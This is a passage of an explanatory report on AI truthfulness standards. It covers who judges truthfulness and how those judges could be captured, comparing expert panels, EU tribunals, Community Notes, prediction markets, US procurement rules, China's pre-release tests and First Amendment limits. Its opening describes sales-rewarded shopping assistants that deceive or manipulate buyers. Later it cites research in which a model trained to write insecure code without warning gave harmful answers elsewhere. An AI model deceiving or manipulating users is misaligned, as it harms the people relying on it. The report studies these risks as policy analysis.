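An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would reward several shopping assistants for sales, train half of them not to state falsehoods, and show a truthfulness certificate to a random half of the participants in each group. Participants would spend real money, and the researchers would record what participants believed about the products and how often they bought something worse than the best option. In the example, the share of bad decisions would rise from 5% to 8% if all the deception were displaced. With about 1,060 people in each group, the experiment would have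 an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Collman would be right about these assistants if people with a truthful assistant and a certificate made worse decisions than people with neither. If they made better decisions, the certificate would be worthwhile even if some manipulation had moved to other means. Comparing the truthful and ordinary assistants among people who saw no certificate would show how much manipulation had moved, and including the two groups who saw a certificate would show the effect of the certificate itself.

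To test the reply, some participants would also have software that automatically asked a follow-up question after every recommendation, while others could choose whether to ask one. If only the automatic questions helped, it would be better to build them into users' software than to advise users to be careful. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with assistants that have a long history of each participant's conversations, because Collman expects follow-up questioning to fail there.

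## Who judges, and how the judges could be captured

Paying a certifier from a neutral fund protects it from developers, but not from whoever controls the fund. Evans and colleagues worry that a government, company or faction could capture a judging body and use it for propaganda or censorship. They compare the worst version of their proposal to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

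### How a wrong ruling could spread

Suppose a governing party fills an adjudication body with sympathisers, who rule that a minister never took bribes, although he did. Every developer now faces a penalty if its system repeats the accusation, so it disappears from every chatbot's answers, whereas a falsehood printed in one newspaper can be contradicted in others. Developers train new systems on the body's published rulings, and the body tunes its automated checkers to predict them. People who use chatbots for research write articles that leave out the bribes. When the body reviews the case, it finds little recent writing that supports the accusation, and it gets the same answer, that the minister is innocent, from every system it has approved as truthful.

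A captured certifier could do more damage because it judges whole systems. Evans and colleagues warn that it could require systems to be "brainwashed". If it passed only systems that consistently treated the minister as honest, their answers might reflect that assumption even on questions no judge had considered, such as whether a building contract was fair.

Honest judges can also enforce a mistake. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In 2021 it accepted that the virus could spread through the air. An adjudicator who had treated the first statement as settled would have penalised chatbots for correctly telling people that the virus could spread this way, which was a good reason to open windows.

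Evans and colleagues expect a captured standard to do limited harm, because the rules would cover only AI systems' statements, and people could still publish the truth. But they admit that the standard could also reach human speech if people came to expect a sworn confirmation from an AI assistant whenever someone made a claim.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to let a system contradict the consensus if it adds a caveat. A chatbot could say that the adjudicator would probably consider its next statement false, then make the statement so that people could reassess it. Evans and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if an opinion is banned even with a caveat. A captured body could abolish the exemption for statements with caveats, but only publicly.

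They also want rulings to depend on evidence and not on earlier rulings. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the body reviews each claim once a year and gives its previous score a weight of w:

new score = (w × previous score) + ((1 − w) × score the evidence now supports)

Suppose a judging body reviews claims once a year, and each new score is a weighted average of the old score and the score the evidence now supports, with weight w on the old score. If a claim has a score of 0.1 and new evidence supports 0.9, the score reaches 0.5 at the first review when w is 0.5, but takes 14 years to get there when w is 0.95. The body may give old rulings this much weight without meaning to, because a checker trained on them will tend to repeat them. It should therefore test its checkers on claims whose status has changed.

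Evans and colleagues tentatively suggest having several judging bodies, at least while the institutions are new, but note that this makes it more likely that at least one is captured. If each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that a majority are is 0.9%. Several bodies therefore help if a penalty requires a majority, and make things worse if any one of them can impose it. These figures don't hold if one government appoints all five, because the chances of capture are then no longer independent. If developers or users can choose among bodies, there is also a risk that each political camp will choose AI systems approved by a body that shares its views.

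The last safeguard is to spread the judging among many people, as Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets do. One critic, in an online exchange with the authors, called this too optimistic, since many people complain of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and academia. The critic argued that software projects and prediction markets avoid much of this trouble because people soon find out who was right, for example by seeing whether a program works. But no market can settle what causes differences in outcomes between two social groups. Where quick feedback is missing, nobody seems to know how to prevent capture, whether judging is centralised or not.

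One author largely accepted these points, but maintained that some academic disciplines are good at finding the truth on complex subjects. Another replied that capture is a matter of degree, and that even a somewhat biased body would probably judge most questions fairly, because most questions people ask, such as whether a doctor has experience in a particular field, have no political side. The critic answered that a system trained by a biased judge may stop trying to tell the truth at all, and then mislead people in unpredictable ways. Betley and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of spread in 2025. They trained models to write insecure computer code without warning users, and the models also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nobody has shown that mildly biased rulings have a similar effect.

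### Expert panels and tribunals

Experts can judge difficult subjects, but whoever appoints them strongly influences the verdict. In June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and chose replacements. That December the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. If a truthfulness standard had relied on the committee, chatbots would have had to change their answers when its membership changed. Giving members fixed terms and having several organisations appoint them would slow such a change.

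Independent experts can also be wrong. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study misjudged many of the hidden test claims, but did much better once they could weigh evidence from AI checkers.

Courts and tribunals add rules of procedure and hear both sides. The European Union has created something close to a large-scale tribunal for speech. Under its Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove or keep a post before a private body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays most of the cost but doesn't have to follow the decision.

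According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, reported that users won about three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. That figure includes decisions that users won by default because the platform didn't supply the disputed content.

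No one appears to have had independent judges re-decide a sample of these cases, so the bodies' accuracy is unknown. The bodies also judge whether a post broke the law or a platform's rules, which is seldom a question of truth. Users choose the body, so one that often rules for users may attract more cases and earn more fees, which is the reverse of the problem with Gujarat's auditors.

Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so 1,800 disputes are a tiny share. A tribunal for AI statements could also review only a tiny share of those statements, so it would be best suited to serious cases that set an example for others.

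### Crowds that have to agree across viewpoints

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on ordinary users. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A simple majority would let the larger political side win, so X's program looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful. It fits a formula to all the ratings:

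predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to state their politics. It shows a note if the note's quality term is at least about 0.4. Suppose the overall average is 0.3, and 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes on a scale from 0 to 1.

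| | Average left rating | Average right rating | Average of all 100 ratings | Quality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Note A has the higher average only because more left-leaning people rated it. The formula attributes much of its support to slant, so X would show only Note B. (The real program makes further corrections, such as shrinking estimates that rest on few ratings.)

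The notes that appear seem to be accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues examined 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes written between 2021 and March 2025 never appeared on X. Notes that did appear took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

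Many of the hidden notes may have been poor. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, therefore looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X did not show all users the notes on 209 of these posts, or 74%.

An adjudicator that condemned only statements both sides recognised as false would be hard for either side to capture. It would rarely penalise a true statement, but it would often miss partisan falsehoods. This may be acceptable under the 2021 proposal, which seeks to prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to conform. A crowd can judge only the statements it sees, and most conversations with chatbots are private. X's owner could change the formula, but outsiders can check the results because the company publishes its code and ratings.

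### Markets and the people who settle them

A prediction market gives people a financial reason to be right, and its prices can react within minutes, but somebody still has to declare which side won.

In March 2025, Polymarket, a large prediction market, had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. Ukraine and the United States didn't sign one until 30 April, but the market settled as "yes" in March. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a separate system called UMA, in which people vote in proportion to how many of its digital tokens they have committed. One large holder reportedly cast five million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds.

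UMA voters also lose a little money if they vote with the minority, which gives them a reason to predict how others will vote instead of checking what happened. When traders expect a false settlement, the market price moves toward the false outcome. An adjudicator that reopens cases when prices move should therefore decide them from documents rather than from the price.

| Judge | Main route to capture | Speed | Coverage | Evidence of accuracy |
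|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Appointments and funding | Often weeks or months | Few cases, but difficult ones | 60.8% on hidden tests, rising to 90.9% with help |
| Tribunal | Appointments, fees and choice of tribunal | Normally up to 90 days in the EU scheme | Only disputes that someone brings | No independent measure of the EU bodies |
| Crowd | The platform's owner or coordinated raters | 14 days on average for displayed notes in 2025 | Public posts; under 10% of notes appear | 97.5% of displayed vaccine notes |
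| Prediction market | Whoever settles the bets | Prices move within minutes | Questions with a clear outcome and date | Depends on an honest settlement |

These judges could check one another. For example, a panel could investigate a statement, but its ruling would take effect only if a jury with varied political views found the reasoning acceptable. Capturing the panel would then not be enough to impose a partisan ruling.

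### The American government as a buyer

Existing government requirements have fewer such checks. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. That December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, issued instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo gives the aim as reliable outputs without harmful ideological bias.

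Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A second principle, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

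The agency that buys a model decides whether it complies with OMB's memo. OMB appoints no independent judge and sets no maximum rate of falsehoods. The agency must ask the vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to create their own processes for staff to report violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

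Agencies have since written these powers into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, lets the department send a notice of non-compliance and set a deadline for correction. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department may withhold payment, suspend some of the AI system's functions or seek termination. The contractor must also recheck the system every year. The Pentagon followed in October with model contract terms that give contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the terms to each purchase, and *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports concern that officials could apply the broad language unevenly.

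Critics object most to the lack of definitions. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations argued in August that the government never explains how to measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity", yet could use its own benchmarks to decide who had complied. A developer might then alter its model to suit the president of the day. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the same draft contract terms. Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticises OMB's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for examining existing contracts too little. Both complaints can be right, because a vague rule lets officials accept one vendor's own tests and pursue another over a single answer.

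The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote the draft and later softened its wording. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes the first version, from March, which prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and could make a contractor pay decommissioning costs after a termination. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the September version, which took effect on 19 October, replaces most of this with a duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

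The government kept considerable discretion, though. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes the milder text but thinks an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. Contractors also have a new duty to report within seven days a change that makes a model's outputs materially less truthful, which would be useful in any truthfulness standard.

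No agency appears to have publicly terminated a contract under M-26-04 by November 2026. The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how much a customer of this size can do, though it involved a different power and wasn't about truthfulness. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has since stopped using the company's products, while the California ruling against wider restrictions still stands.

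A government can also restrict the truth by keeping a system silent. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a site for federal information. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that the chatbot correctly told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. A day later it replied to the same question that it did not analyse past elections. It still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation, and it is unclear whether anyone in the administration ordered the change. A rule against false statements would not catch a refusal like this, so anyone monitoring for capture should also record which subjects a system stops discussing.

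### China's tests before release

China regulates what chatbots may tell the general public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are meant to promote the technology while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. A draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires only that providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. GSA similarly moved from requiring results to requiring effort. The Interim Measures also prohibit false and harmful information and require content to uphold "core socialist values".

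Providers must undergo a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, sets out tests with exact sizes and pass marks.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
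| Questions the system should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the system should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy. The list includes inaccuracy mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice, where it means a serious conflict with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. A new discovery that contradicts the mainstream view could fail this test, and Evans and colleagues fear that consensus could be frozen in this way.

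The refusal test can directly penalise a system for telling the truth. The system must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions, and an accurate answer counts against it as much as a false one. The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, since it stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that avoids every mention of Chinese history or politics. But the authorities' rules decide which questions go in each bank.

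Critics argue that such rules produce censorship and falsehoods. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese politics than models from elsewhere, and gave more inaccurate answers. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Pan and Xu's study is better evidence, because the center is part of a rival government. Neither source shows how much of the difference is due to the tests and how much to censored training data.

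### What the First Amendment allows

An American law that imposed similar tests on every chatbot would almost certainly conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. Four of the six justices rejected any general exception for false statements and, like Evans and colleagues, mentioned Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The other two thought a narrower law might survive, such as one requiring proof of specific harm.

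Evans and colleagues left harm and intent out of their 2021 proposal because both are hard to prove. This poses a legal difficulty, since courts have often relied on these elements to distinguish punishable falsehoods from protected speech. Laws about AI have had similar trouble, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

A state could reply that a chatbot's output isn't anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. The decision did not settle the question for other courts. Even if an AI system has no rights, its developer may claim a right to decide what it expresses, and users may claim a right to receive information.

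Narrower rules are much safer under the First Amendment. It doesn't protect fraud or false commercial advertising, so a state could probably punish an insurer whose AI assistant misstated what a policy covered. Private certifiers can set whatever standard they like for companies that volunteer to be certified.

The government also has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use, but the Supreme Court has limited how far that control can extend. In 2013 the court ruled that the government could not make groups that received money to fight HIV adopt its views on prostitution as their own. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably demand particular behaviour from the chatbot it pays for, but not from the version the developer sells to everyone else. A developer may still change both versions if maintaining one model is cheaper, and a court would then have no order to strike down.
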